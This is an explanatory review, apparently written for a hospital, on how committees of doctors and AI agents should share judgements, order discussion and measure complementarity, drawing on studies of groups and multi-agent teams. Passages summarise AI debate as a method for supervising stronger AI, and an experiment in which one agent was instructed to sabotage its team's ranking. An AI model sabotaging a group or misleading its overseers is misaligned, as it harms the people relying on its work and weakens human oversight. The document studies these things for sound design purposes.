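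Members should be more cautious about sharing yes-or-no verdicts than numerical estimates. Becker (2018) notes in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, the dissertation that includes the 2017 experiment, that confident people tend to be more accurate on yes-or-no questions only when the majority is already right. Sharing verdicts could therefore enlarge a wrong majority, whereas a wrong average would correct itself, though he had found no experiment that tested this for people simply exchanging verdicts. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that in laboratory tests of a similar exchange, a group's final accuracy depended strongly on how likely people were to answer confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from participants who were willing to say they were undecided. The committee should therefore reveal complication estimates before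 votes and let members record "undecided" in the first round.

### Choosing the order of disclosure

Announcing verdicts one at a time can waste most of a group's knowledge. Suppose the seven members speak in turn, each would be right 80% of the time alone, and their errors are unrelated. If the first two say yes, a third member who privately leans towards no has one judgement against two, and does best to say yes. Every later member is in the same position, so their announcements add no information. Economists call this an informational cascade.

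The first two members are both wrong 4% of the time, and if they split, a wrong lead can still form later. If members go by their own judgement whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, the committee reaches the wrong verdict 6.3% of the time. A majority of seven private votes would be wrong 3.3% of the time.

Revealing all seven figures at once avoids the cascade and takes almost no extra time. The software should show each figure and not just the average, because in Lorenz's experiment the truth ended up further from the centre of the estimates when students saw only the average. Members would then revise their figures privately before anyone explains theirs.

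Members have to give their explanations one at a time. The chair could ask the most junior doctor first, then the other doctors, then the agents, and speak last herself. The agents would follow the doctors because the doctors may give a fluent agent's figure too much weight. This order is a precaution based on the cascade arithmetic, and the experiments above did not test it. It could reduce trust if senior doctors feel that the chair is holding them back, and waste time if a late speaker has the one fact that settles the question.

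### Keeping an old question open

The committee also faces decisions that it can revisit as results come in. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled such decisions in 2007 and 2010 as researchers choosing repeatedly between two options. Fazelpour and Rubin use the same kind of model in *Diversity and homophily in group inquiry*. For each batch of cases, an agent tries only the option it currently thinks is better, shares the results with the agents it is connected to, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

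Suppose seven wards can each use the present treatment, which is known to work for 50% of patients, or a new one that in fact works for 55%. A ward that tries the new treatment on ten patients has a 26% chance of seeing it work for fewer than five. If every ward sees all the results and the early ones happen to be poor, all seven go back to the present treatment, and no new results can correct the mistake. If each ward sees the results of only two others, some wards will probably keep using the new treatment, and their better results can later reach the wards that stopped. Philosophers call this temporary spread of opinion transient diversity.

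*Talk Less to Strangers* (2024) finds a similar benefit in a single decision. In its simulation, members of different subgroups each hold some of the arguments and exchange them one at a time until all agree. When members talked mostly within their own subgroup, disagreements between subgroups lasted longer, so members had time to raise arguments that would otherwise have gone unspoken. The teams made better decisions but took longer to reach them.

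Later work has questioned how general Zollman's result is. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed in 2017 that sparse communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, with options of similar quality, few researchers and small batches of data. Larger batches are less likely to mislead. In the ward example, the chance that the new treatment looks worse than the old one falls from 26% with ten patients to 13% with 100 and to less than 0.1% with 1,000. Frey and Šešelja changed several of Zollman's simplifying assumptions in 2020 and concluded that the effect of connectedness depends heavily on context.

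Fazelpour and Rubin found that the benefit of slowing the spread of results also depends on how members respond to one another. In their model, networks in which agents connected mostly to similar agents generally did better than random networks. But pressure to conform, meaning to do what others do regardless of the evidence, generally made groups do worse, especially in those networks of mostly similar connections. A hospital that splits its committee into two close-knit camps could therefore lose more through conformity than it gains from the slower spread.

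Groups searching for better solutions face the same choice. According to Hemmatian and colleagues, Mason and colleagues (2008) found that densely connected groups did best on easy problems because a good solution spread quickly. On harder, rugged problems, sparser networks did better because members kept exploring different solutions. But in 2012, Mason and Watts found that well-connected groups did better even on a problem that should have suited sparse ones. The evidence is therefore too mixed to justify keeping members from seeing one another's views by default.

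A compromise is to start with few connections between members and add more over time. Hemmatian and colleagues cite work showing that networks that grow denser in this way can outperform any fixed structure, because members explore separately and then pool what they find. If the committee is rewriting a complicated discharge protocol, two subgroups could draft separately for a fortnight and then merge. For a simple dose adjustment, everyone should share results right away.

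Limits on sharing do the most harm when patients are waiting. Wards that have not heard that the new treatment works will keep giving patients the worse one. Staff who later learn that the hospital had the results may also trust it less. The hospital should set an end date for the limits in advance and share any evidence of serious harm immediately.

### When agents share too often

AI agents can exchange messages far faster than wards can exchange results. *The Cost of Consensus* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agents should share. Four simulated agents, which were simple programs and not language models, searched a 50-by-50 grid for a hidden target. Each agent started in a corner, could see the 25 cells around it, and moved one cell per step towards the cell it rated most likely to hold the target. A run lasted up to 200 steps, enough for one agent to see at most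 about 40% of the grid. It succeeded if a required number of agents, from two to four, reached the target in time.

Farr and colleagues compared four rules for messages:

- The agents send nothing.
- At every step, each agent sends its single likeliest cell and how uncertain it is.
- At every step, each agent sends its five likeliest cells with their probabilities, and how uncertain it is.
- Each agent sends the same content as under the third rule, but only if its uncertainty has changed by at least 0.20 since its last message.

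Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p* over all the cells, measures an agent's uncertainty. It is zero when the agent is sure of one cell and about 7.8 nats when all 2,500 cells seem equally likely. When agents combine messages, they give more weight to senders that are more certain.

To measure how far apart two agents' beliefs are, Farr and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For beliefs *P* and *Q*, let *M* be their average. Then

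JSD = ½ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*M*)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when the beliefs are identical and at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The doctor who is 90% sure that a protocol is safe and the agent that is 40% sure have beliefs over "safe" and "unsafe" of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6), with an average of (0.65, 0.35). The doctor's sum is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.65) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.35) = 0.168. The agent's is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.65) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.35) = 0.129. The divergence is the average of the two sums, 0.148. For a larger group, Farr and colleagues average the divergence over every pair.

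They look for a failure they call malignant epistemic herding, in which the agents agree but are wrong. They count it whenever a run fails and the average divergence is below a threshold. The table gives the results when two agents had to reach the target.

| Rule for messages | Successful runs | Average steps to success | Messages per run | Failed runs in which the agents agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
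| None | 40.4% | 121 | 0 | 0% |
| Likeliest cell, every step | 38.8% | 82 | 1,856 | 96.3% |
| Five likeliest cells, every step | 63.9% | 86 | 1,537 | 99.0% |
| Five likeliest cells, only after a change | 73.4% | 94 | 19 | 6.2% |

Sending only a conclusion worked no better than sending nothing, except when all four agents had to arrive, where it helped greatly (38.5% against 1.6%). Sending probabilities worked much better. Sending them only after a change cut the number of messages by more than 98% and raised success further, though successful runs took about seven more steps.

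Repetition is harmful because the agents count the same evidence more than once. Suppose an agent tells a doctor that a trial makes a protocol three times as likely to be safe as unsafe. Starting from even odds, she should be 75% sure it is safe. If the agent repeats this twice and she treats each message as new evidence, the odds become 27 to 1 and she is 96% sure. On the grid, a confident agent makes the others believe more strongly in the cell it favours. They send their beliefs back, and the first agent becomes more certain still. The agents never see a target that isn't there, so their confidence in a wrong cell probably starts with the small random differences in their initial beliefs.

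The figures on agreement overstate the problem somewhat. The definition does not require the agents to be confident of a wrong cell, so it also covers runs in which they shared everything and found nothing. The paper is also inconsistent about its threshold, giving 0.2 nats in the definition and 0.1 elsewhere. The doctor and the agent in the example have a value of 0.148, so they would count as agreeing under one threshold but not the other. The success rates don't depend on this definition, so they are better evidence that the agents were sharing too often.

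The best threshold depends on the aim. When three agents had to arrive, a threshold of 0.20 gave a success rate of 69.5%, and the agents agreed in 8.9% of failed runs, the lowest share. A threshold of 0.35 raised the success rate to 75.5%, but the agents agreed in 19% of failed runs. All the agents had the same abilities and moved by the same simple rule, so these numbers will not apply to a hospital.

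The committee can borrow the idea of speaking only when something has changed, but not the entropy formula, which measures how sure an agent is and not what it is sure of. An agent that goes straight from 80% sure that a protocol is safe to 20% sure has the same entropy as before, so the rule would keep it silent. The hospital could instead have agents report whenever their probability moves by ten points and name the evidence that moved it. Doctors may take an agent's silence for agreement, so the chair should tell them it only means the agent's view hasn't changed much.

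### When the hub is an AI agent

A hub is a member through whom most of a group's messages pass. The chair is a hub if members report only to her, and so is an agent that summarises everyone's views for the rest. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* notes that routing messages through a core almost guarantees that someone in the core has access to all the critical information, but that the core can become a bottleneck.

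Hemmatian and colleagues argue that it matters whether a person or an AI agent fills this position. A person passes on less, and more slowly, but can answer for the decision and is better at noticing when something looks odd. An AI agent passes on more and can be copied, which brings the group to agreement sooner. Faster agreement helps on easy problems, but on hard ones the group may settle before exploring enough. This comparison is a conjecture, drawn from separate studies of human groups and AI groups. The table shows which of their related claims are supported by experiments on mixed or human groups.

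| Arrangement | Expected effect | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI agent as the hub | Faster agreement, but too early on hard problems unless the group deliberately adds variety | Conjecture |
| One person directing many AI agents | More output, but checking piles up with the person | Conjecture |
| AI agents exchanging views faster than people can | The whole group drifts to the agents' pace unless it adds checkpoints at a human pace | Conjecture |
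| An AI agent linking separate groups of people | Information spreads faster, but distorted and more uniform | Conjecture |
| An AI system choosing who is connected to whom | More cooperation among people | Experiment by McKee and colleagues (2023) |
| Members who are best at inferring others' thoughts in the most central positions | Better team performance | Experiments by Westby and Riedl (2023) |

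The checkpoints are the easiest of these ideas to adopt. If the committee's three agents can message one another freely, they may agree on a protocol before any doctor has opened the file. The hospital could block those messages until all four doctors have recorded their first judgements. The agents lose little by waiting, and the doctors then see three separate opinions instead of one.

Hemmatian and colleagues propose testing the conjecture about hubs by putting a person and then an AI agent in the same position and holding everything else fixed. Until someone does, the committee can avoid relying on either kind of hub for first judgements by having the software show every member's statement side by side, unsummarised. Seven short statements take longer to read than one summary, but no member then controls what the others see.

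## Running the discussion

After members have recorded their first judgements and seen one another's figures, they still have to talk, because discussion can change their conclusions, while averages and votes only combine them. A useful discussion brings out facts that only one member holds and lets a member who really knows more prevail. It also keeps an objection open until somebody has answered it, even when the meeting is running late.

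### When the shared facts point the wrong way

Psychologists use a task called a hidden profile, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985, to test whether group members share information that only some of them have. The facts every member knows favour one option, but all the facts together favour another. The group can find the better option only if members pool their private information.

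Suppose the committee is judging a surgical protocol, and each fact about it is worth one complication per 100 patients, for or against. All seven members know that the protocol leads to fewer wound infections, blood clots and chest infections, but to more nausea that needs treatment. Four members also each know of one other drawback. One doctor has seen patients fall at home, and another knows that the painkiller reacts badly with a drug many frail patients take. One agent has found extra emergency visits in the hospital's database, and another has found late bleeding in the appendix of a trial.

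| Whose facts | For the protocol | Against it | Apparent effect per 100 patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A member who knows only the shared facts | 3 | 1 | 2 fewer complications |
| A member who also knows a private fact | 3 | 2 | 1 fewer complication |
| All seven together | 3 | 5 | 2 more complications |

All seven members would vote for the protocol, although it is worse than the current treatment, so a stricter voting rule wouldn't help. Having members record their judgements privately before the discussion wouldn't help either, because all seven are honest and wrong in the same direction.

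The facts that everyone knows will weigh against the protocol only if at least three of the four private facts are mentioned. Suppose that anyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. A given shared fact will then come up in 92% of meetings (1 − 0.7⁷), a given private fact in 30%, and three or more private facts in about 8%. If the chair's questions gave each holder of a private fact an 80% chance of mentioning it, three or more would come up in 82% of meetings.

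The people who hold the private facts may be especially unlikely to share them, because each fact is evidence against their own verdict. A doctor who favours the protocol has little reason to bring up the falls, and nobody will ask about them when all seven have just said yes.

Disagreement can prompt people to examine a decision more closely. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) had 135 three-person groups choose among four job candidates. When all three members first preferred the same wrong candidate, the group hardly ever found the best one. Groups whose members first preferred different candidates succeeded significantly more often, even if none of them preferred the best candidate, and more often still if one did. One dissenter helped as much as three members who all disagreed. Most of the benefit came from more intense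 discussion, and some came from using the information in a less biased way.

An objector can therefore help a group without being right, but only when there are at least three options. If a committee can only accept or reject and everyone else is wrong, anyone who disagrees must be right. The hospital could make room for objections that are wrong but useful by adding options, such as running a pilot first or accepting the protocol only for patients who aren't frail. The groups in the experiment were all human, so it is unclear whether an objection from an AI agent would make doctors re-examine the evidence in the same way.

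### Whether a team follows its expert

A group can hear what its best-informed member knows and still give it too little weight. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested this with teams of four AI agents. The agents answered alone, then discussed the question for four rounds, speaking in random order. The team's answer was the majority of their final answers. To compare a team with its expert, the researchers used the relative synergy gap:

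relative synergy gap = (expert's score − team's score) / expert's score

If the expert would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and the team answers 72 correctly, the gap is 10%. A gap of zero means the team did as well as its expert. For tasks scored by errors, the gap is the team's extra error divided by the expert's error.

In two of the tasks, teams ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a yacht fire at sea. In another, they ranked four candidates for student president. A team's error is the total number of places its items are out of position, so an item ranked third that belongs first adds two. The researchers gave one agent the expert information. In some runs they also told the other agents who the expert was, and instructed them to start from its ranking and avoid averaging. The table gives the errors.

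| Task | Expert alone | Team with one named expert | Team in which all four have the expert's information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moon crash | 15.0 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht fire | 21.4 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

By the relative measure, teams with a named expert made errors 59% to 82% larger than the expert's. On the two survival tasks, these teams did no better than teams that didn't know who the expert was. Teams had trouble when one agent knew more than the others, but they did about as well as the expert when all four agents had the information, so talking did not itself add mistakes. Only nine runs per task tested teams in which all four had the information.

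The transcripts suggest that compromise is one reason. In one discussion of the Moon crash, the expert explained that a portable heater deserved a low rank because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another agent called these valid points, then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. The researchers used a model to classify such remarks, and two people who checked 50 conversations agreed with it 94% of the time. Teams that compromised more had larger gaps on the Moon and student president tasks (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), while teams whose other members deferred to the expert had smaller ones. The yacht task showed the same tendency, but it could be due to chance.

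These correlations do not prove that compromise caused the errors. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they did not compare trained models with untrained ones. They also used software to search for a better instruction. On the Moon task, the best one told agents to "copy the expert exactly", which left them nothing to discuss. It cut the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, still worse than the expert's 13.6.

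Teams did better on questions that have right answers. The researchers also tested teams of four different models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The table shows the percentage correct, and the last column gives the relative synergy gap.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Discussion | Discussion with the expert named | Best single model | At least one member right | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
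| Exam questions (MMLU Pro) | 83 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 | 6.3% |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 73 | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 | 14.4% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 44 | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 | 18.1% |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 14 | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 | 41.1% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 61 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79 | 20.3% |

The "expert" in the last column is an ideal team that adopts the right answer whenever any member has it. This standard is strict because it counts lucky guesses, and nobody could meet it without knowing the answers. Teams that discussed without a named expert scored at most two points below their best single model on four of the benchmarks, a gap that could easily be chance with 100 questions. On mathematics they scored 10.5 points below it.

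The abstract links losses of up to 41.1% to teams that knew who the expert was, but the gaps in the table are for teams that did not know. The same formula gives gaps of about 4% to 24% when the researchers named the expert, and those teams beat the best single model on four benchmarks. However, the researchers chose an expert for each question by checking who had answered it correctly, while a hospital can only name a member who has done well on similar protocols.

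Discussion beat a vote without discussion on all five benchmarks. The gain was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5 alone got 29% right and its three teammates got 12.5% to 15%. The team scored 14% in a plain vote, where the weaker models could outvote GPT-5, and 28% after discussion, so the agents evidently recognised some better answers. One possible reason they used expertise so poorly in the ranking tasks is that a ranking always has a middle position to settle on, while a multiple-choice question usually doesn't. If so, the committee should worry more about compromise when it estimates a complication rate than when it votes.

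Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight agents on the ranking tasks and found that larger teams fell further behind their expert. But compromise also seemed to protect the teams. When one member was given the worst possible ranking and told to sabotage the team, the others did hardly any worse. They probably diluted any ranking far from their own, whether it came from an expert or a saboteur. Nobody had expert information in the sabotage test, so it is unclear whether a team could follow an expert and resist a saboteur at the same time.

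All the models in these tests are now out of date. The ranking tasks used two small ones, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Some benchmark teams included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer generations have replaced, and others included much older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers did not test people, but they contrast their teams with older experiments in which groups of people did as well as their expert once they knew who the expert was. Doctors on the committee might therefore defer to a named specialist while the agents look for a middle figure, though no one has tested this.

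Telling teams who knew what helped most in a version of the student president task that was a true hidden profile. Each of the four agents knew private facts about a different candidate, and the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong ranking. Teams made errors 66% larger than those of a single agent with all the facts. When the researchers told them which agent knew about which candidate, the excess fell to 17%, which could be due to chance. In the survival tasks, the same kind of information helped little. In a 2025 benchmark of 65 hidden profiles that Pappu and colleagues cite, stronger models also had trouble with scattered facts.

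### Discussion when everyone has the same evidence

A discussion has less to offer when no member knows a fact that the others don't. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In a debate, two AI debaters argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. In this study, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over pairs of statements about science and technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them.

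Across five experiments, 507 people acted as judges. In the basic experiment, 92 people chose a statement, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. The group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the gain could come from people guessing again. Other participants questioned a single AI consultant that argued for one answer, whether or not it was right. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

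In two further experiments, people discussed the question after reading the debate. In the human-only sessions, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. In the hybrid sessions, each person exchanged messages with two AI models instructed to argue for opposite answers.

| Session | People | Right before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
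| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-only | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Hybrid | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Neither change after discussion is significant. In the human-only sessions, six people moved from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. Average confidence still rose by about five points in both kinds of session, so people became more confident without becoming more accurate.

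One would expect this if members had nothing new to tell each other. Everyone in a room had read the same debate, and few people knew much about the topics beforehand. In the hybrid sessions, the AI models argued for assigned sides, so their positions were not evidence of which answer was right. They mostly gave the person another short debate on the same question. In the hospital committee, by contrast, the doctors and agents bring different evidence, and the agents give their own judgements.

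The researchers also combined people's answers without discussion. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and took the majority vote of their answers after reading it. The majorities were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident people had more weight. These figures suggest that a vote can give a similar result without a meeting if all members have read the same file, but they do not show that voting beats discussion, since no group took part in both.

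Panels of AI judges did less well. The researchers instructed some judges to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring consensus cut accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, while discussion without that requirement left it almost unchanged. Judges in the minority gave way 54% of the time when the panel had to agree and 25% when it did not. Without the consensus requirement, minority judges gave up a right answer 26% of the time and corrected a wrong one 18% of the time.

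Panels of seven judges that mixed different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, while panels of seven copies of one model fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the mixed panels, minorities were also more likely to keep their position when they were right than when they were wrong. But the judges in those panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the mix of models may not explain the whole gain. The judges' false beliefs came from instructions that also told them to change their minds if the debate gave good reasons, so it is hard to tell whether judges who changed their minds were persuaded or were following instructions.

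### Why the studies of mixed discussion differ

*Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025) offers a way to predict whether discussion will improve a group's answers. It reports that discussion can improve answers among people and between people and AI, but falls short among AI agents alone. It attributes the gains to knowledge-certainty diversity, which means that one member tends to be unsure on the cases where another is more likely to be right.

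Suppose a doctor judges 100 past protocols and gets 80 right, while an agent gets 70 right. The doctor feels sure about 60 and gets 57 of those right, but she gets only 23 of the other 40 right. The agent is right 70% of the time in both groups. If the doctor follows the agent whenever she is unsure, she gets 57 + 28 = 85 right, more than either would alone. Now suppose she is right 80% of the time whether or not she feels sure. She still makes mistakes that the agent would not, but she has no way of telling when to follow the agent. The paper stresses that two members can excel on different cases and still have little diversity of this kind.

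Carro and colleagues' results suggest that confidence can be a useful sign of accuracy, at least for people. After reading a debate, people in the basic experiment and the human-only sessions were right 61% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when they were at least 85% sure. Discussion then raised confidence but not accuracy, so the committee should use the confidence members recorded before talking.

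This account helps explain why groups of AI agents gained less. Models tend to fail on the same cases, as Li and Hai found, so when an agent is unsure, its partner will often be no better informed. The account also fits the human-only sessions, where everyone had read the same debate. It does not explain why the teams of agents in the ranking tasks compromised instead of following an expert who knew more.

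Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, found that AI agents can make people's posts in a discussion more varied. In November 2026, 221 students took part in nine online threads about Thanksgiving memories. Three threads had only people, and the other six also had four AI agents, one of which got a turn after every two human comments. In three of those six, the agents had personas built from the profiles and writing styles of real Reddit users. The average similarity in meaning among the first 15 human posts in each thread was 0.40 without AI, 0.30 with ordinary agents and 0.31 with agents that had personas.

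The agents may have achieved this by responding to people. Without AI, 63% of the people who posted got no reply, compared with 27% and 21% in the two conditions with agents. The ordinary agents asked a question in 68% of their comments, and the students in those threads felt more heard (5.1 out of 7, against 4.5 without AI). People's posts also covered more topics, including films, games and other holidays. But each condition had only three threads, and people could read earlier posts in their thread before writing their own. The paper also reports no significance test for the difference in similarity.

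The AI agents' own comments were much less varied. In simulated discussions that continued real Reddit threads, comments by GPT-5.2 had an average similarity of 0.54, or 0.46 when the agents had personas, compared with 0.23 for the human comments in the original threads. An agent can therefore draw varied ideas out of people even if its own are conventional.

The Thanksgiving result is not evidence of better decisions, because the topic was holiday memories, which have no right answer, and nobody had to choose anything. Carro and colleagues measured whether people's answers were right, and found little change when AI models argued for set positions. The two results are compatible, because an agent that asks a doctor what she has noticed may bring out a fact only she knows, while an agent that argues a set position gives her only its own arguments. No experiment covered here compared asking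 with arguing on a question with a right answer.

### Rules with some experimental support

None of these experiments tested a committee of people and AI agents choosing treatments, so the evidence for the following rules comes from related settings.

If the committee has an expert on a question, the chair should circulate the expert's evidence as well as the expert's name. In Pappu and colleagues' ranking tasks, teams did about as well as the expert when every member had the same information, but not when members were only told who the expert was and instructed to defer. The chair should circulate the evidence after members have recorded their first judgements, or it will shape all seven.

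She should name experts by subject, telling the members, for example, that the anaesthetist knows about drug interactions and that one agent has searched the readmission records. This is more useful than announcing that the surgeon is the best judge. The student president task supports this, although the survival tasks showed little benefit. If the hospital has a record showing that one member clearly knows more than the others about the whole question, that member may decide better alone.

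The meeting should end with a vote rather than require consensus. Among copies of one model, requiring agreement made lone dissenters give way about twice as often and lowered accuracy. This evidence comes from AI judges, but the committee has three agents whose votes could change in the same way.

Members should also hear the case against a protocol before accepting the case for it. People became more accurate after reading two opposing arguments, but questioning a single advocate made them more confident without making them more accurate. If the protocol's sponsor sends an AI-written summary, the hospital could ask for an equally long argument against the protocol and give members both.

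### Rules that are only plausible

The chair needs to know who holds private facts before she decides who speaks first. On the form for first judgements, members could list evidence on both sides, because every private fact in the worked example counts against its holder's own verdict. Software or an agent could then mark every fact that appears on only one member's list, and a doctor could check the marks. Members with a marked fact would speak first and state the fact without giving a verdict. Then members would explain their figures in the usual order, from the most junior doctor to the chair.

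If the first judgements disagree, the committee already has an objector, and the chair only needs to make sure the objection is answered. If they are unanimous, she could ask the member with the least favourable figure to argue against the protocol. In the worked example, this would be one of the four members with a private fact, who expect the protocol to prevent one complication per 100 patients while the others expect two. This member's doubt would be real, which matters because in Che and Kartik's model a devil's advocate does not make colleagues work harder if they know the advocate's real view. The groups that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied also disagreed because their members held different preferences, so an assigned objector may not have the same effect.

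An AI agent is a less suitable objector because it can very easily produce objections that the doctors would have to spend time answering, and because a lone AI judge often gave way in Carro and colleagues' panels. A narrower task would suit it better, such as finding two facts that count against the protocol, each with a source that a doctor can check.

The objector's role also needs an end, or the committee will never finish or will drop the objection out of fatigue. The objector could write each objection as a question and state what answer would settle it. For example, a doctor worried about falls could agree to withdraw the objection if fewer than two in 100 pilot patients fell at home within thirty days. The role would end when the objector accepts an answer in writing or when the chair's preset time limit runs out. If time runs out, the chair records the objection as unanswered and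 members vote with it in front of them. An agent that withdraws an objection should cite the fact that answered it. A different member should take the role for the next protocol, so colleagues don't get used to ignoring the same person.

After the discussion, every member would enter a new figure. Anyone who changed theirs would give the reason, which could be a new fact, a mistake in their own reasoning, trust in a colleague who knows more, or a wish to settle the matter. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that groups should exchange justifications as well as judgements, and should document disagreement rather than report only the combined result. Suppose all seven members reject the protocol, four because of the falls and three because they trust the surgeon. The chair can then see that the unanimous vote rests on two sources. If a member changed only to settle the matter, she could count that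 member's first judgement instead. She should check an agent's stated reason against the patient records, since an agent can reword its objection without changing its reasoning.

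## Measuring cooperation and diversity together

The hospital can use the committee's records of first judgements, final votes and reasons for changing their minds to check whether members cooperate and whether they still bring different beliefs. No single score measures both, because a unanimous vote can come from well-pooled evidence or from a shared mistake.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that AI agents debating political questions can follow good procedure and reach agreement without bringing different views together, because they may never have been far apart. The paper therefore recommends that evaluators measure diversity as well as procedure and outcome. For the committee, that means checking how far apart the first judgements were before counting agreement as a success.

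Varied wording is a poor sign of varied reasoning. Suppose six members approve a protocol and write that patients recover faster, need less pain relief, leave bed sooner and so on, but all six took their reason from one trial. Counting phrases would wrongly give six separate reasons. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that language models cause this pattern on a large scale, making people's wording more varied and their ideas more alike. They tested this on the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants.

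The result also depends on how the hospital questions the agent. Kirsten and colleagues distinguish the variety in a model's default answers from the variety it shows when a tester probes it or asks outright for alternatives. An agent that raises the same objection to every protocol may be able to raise others, so the chair should ask for them before concluding that it can't.

### Complementarity as a measure

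Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, set out the usual definition in terms of loss, a number that grows with the errors made on a set of cases:

complementarity = 1 if team's loss < min(human's loss, AI's loss), and 0 otherwise

Suppose the chair and her AI adviser judge whether each of 100 patients may follow a protocol, first separately and then together. The table shows the number of wrong judgements.

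| Patients | Chair alone | Adviser alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 frail patients | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| 70 other patients | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| All 100 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Together they make 12 errors, fewer than the adviser's 15, so the measure is 1. But the chair would have done better alone for frail patients, and the total doesn't show this. The measure would also be 1 if the chair made 50 errors, the adviser 48 and the two together 45, although no hospital should accept that many errors.

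Ferrario and colleagues add that the measure ignores how large the gain is and what it costs. In an appendix they define the gain as the lower of the two separate losses minus the team's loss, here 15 − 12 = 3 errors. They then subtract the cost:

net gain = gain − *λ* × cost

The threshold *λ* is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that the institution considers worthwhile. If consulting the adviser takes the chair ten extra hours and the hospital wants at least half an error avoided per hour, the net gain is 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −2. The pair is complementary, but the hospital would do better to spend those hours elsewhere. Another hospital could choose a lower *λ* and reach the opposite conclusion, so Ferrario and colleagues want anyone who reports a net gain to state and justify the threshold.

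Some published results give the size of the gain. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with help from a language model and a standard ordering formula scored 0.534 on average. The better of the two alternatives, people with the formula or the model with the formula, scored 0.484, so the gain was about 10%. A hospital can weigh a figure like that against staff time, which it can't do with a yes-or-no score.

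The remaining objection is that complementarity measures past performance. Nobody can calculate it without the right answers, so it cannot establish whether the chair should trust the adviser about the next patient, and an update to the AI may end it. Ferrario and colleagues would keep it as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, meaning that it usually gives good results on the cases people use it for. They also want other evidence, such as tests on the right kind of patient, staff training, and monitoring after each update.

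Ferrario and colleagues also show that a reliable process need not be complementary. Nobody can improve on an AI that never errs. In a less extreme example, a forensic examiner compares voices with the help of a tested speaker recognition program. The two nearly always agree, so combining their judgments adds little, and every extra check delays a court case. The lab is reliable mainly because it uses the program only under the conditions it was tested for and has colleagues review the work. They therefore advise regulators not to legally require complementarity.

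*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that most of the formal work concerns one person and one AI, and extends it to larger groups. For the hospital committee, a simple version compares the full committee with the four doctors voting alone and the three agents voting alone.

### Whether the answers spread or the reasoning changes

Prompting agents to disagree is a common way of adding diversity. Arman (2026), in *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, tested whether it makes agents reconsider or only makes their answers look different. Five copies of one model discussed a false claim, such as that eating only lemons cures all cancers, as if it were settled. After four turns, the software gave them an authoritative correction. A group counted as recovered if its answers then contained at least two expected keywords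 and a judge model classified it as no longer defending the claim.

Arman tried several interventions. One gave the agents lasting roles, such as a sceptic and a defender of the mainstream view. The others occasionally told every agent to name a distinct flaw or blind spot in the group's consensus, or a counterexample to it, either at random moments or when the answers had become unusually alike. Each figure in the table is the share of 310 discussions, ten on each of 31 claims, in which the group recovered.

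| Intervention | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.9% | 27.1% |
| Lasting roles | 35.8% | not tested |
| Dissent at random moments, about once per discussion | 57.4% | 27.1% |
| Dissent when answers became too alike | 61.6% | 26.1% |

Dissent helped the GPT groups but not the Gemini groups, and the difference is much larger than chance would explain. Choosing when to dissent had no clear advantage over random timing. Lasting roles made the GPT groups worse.

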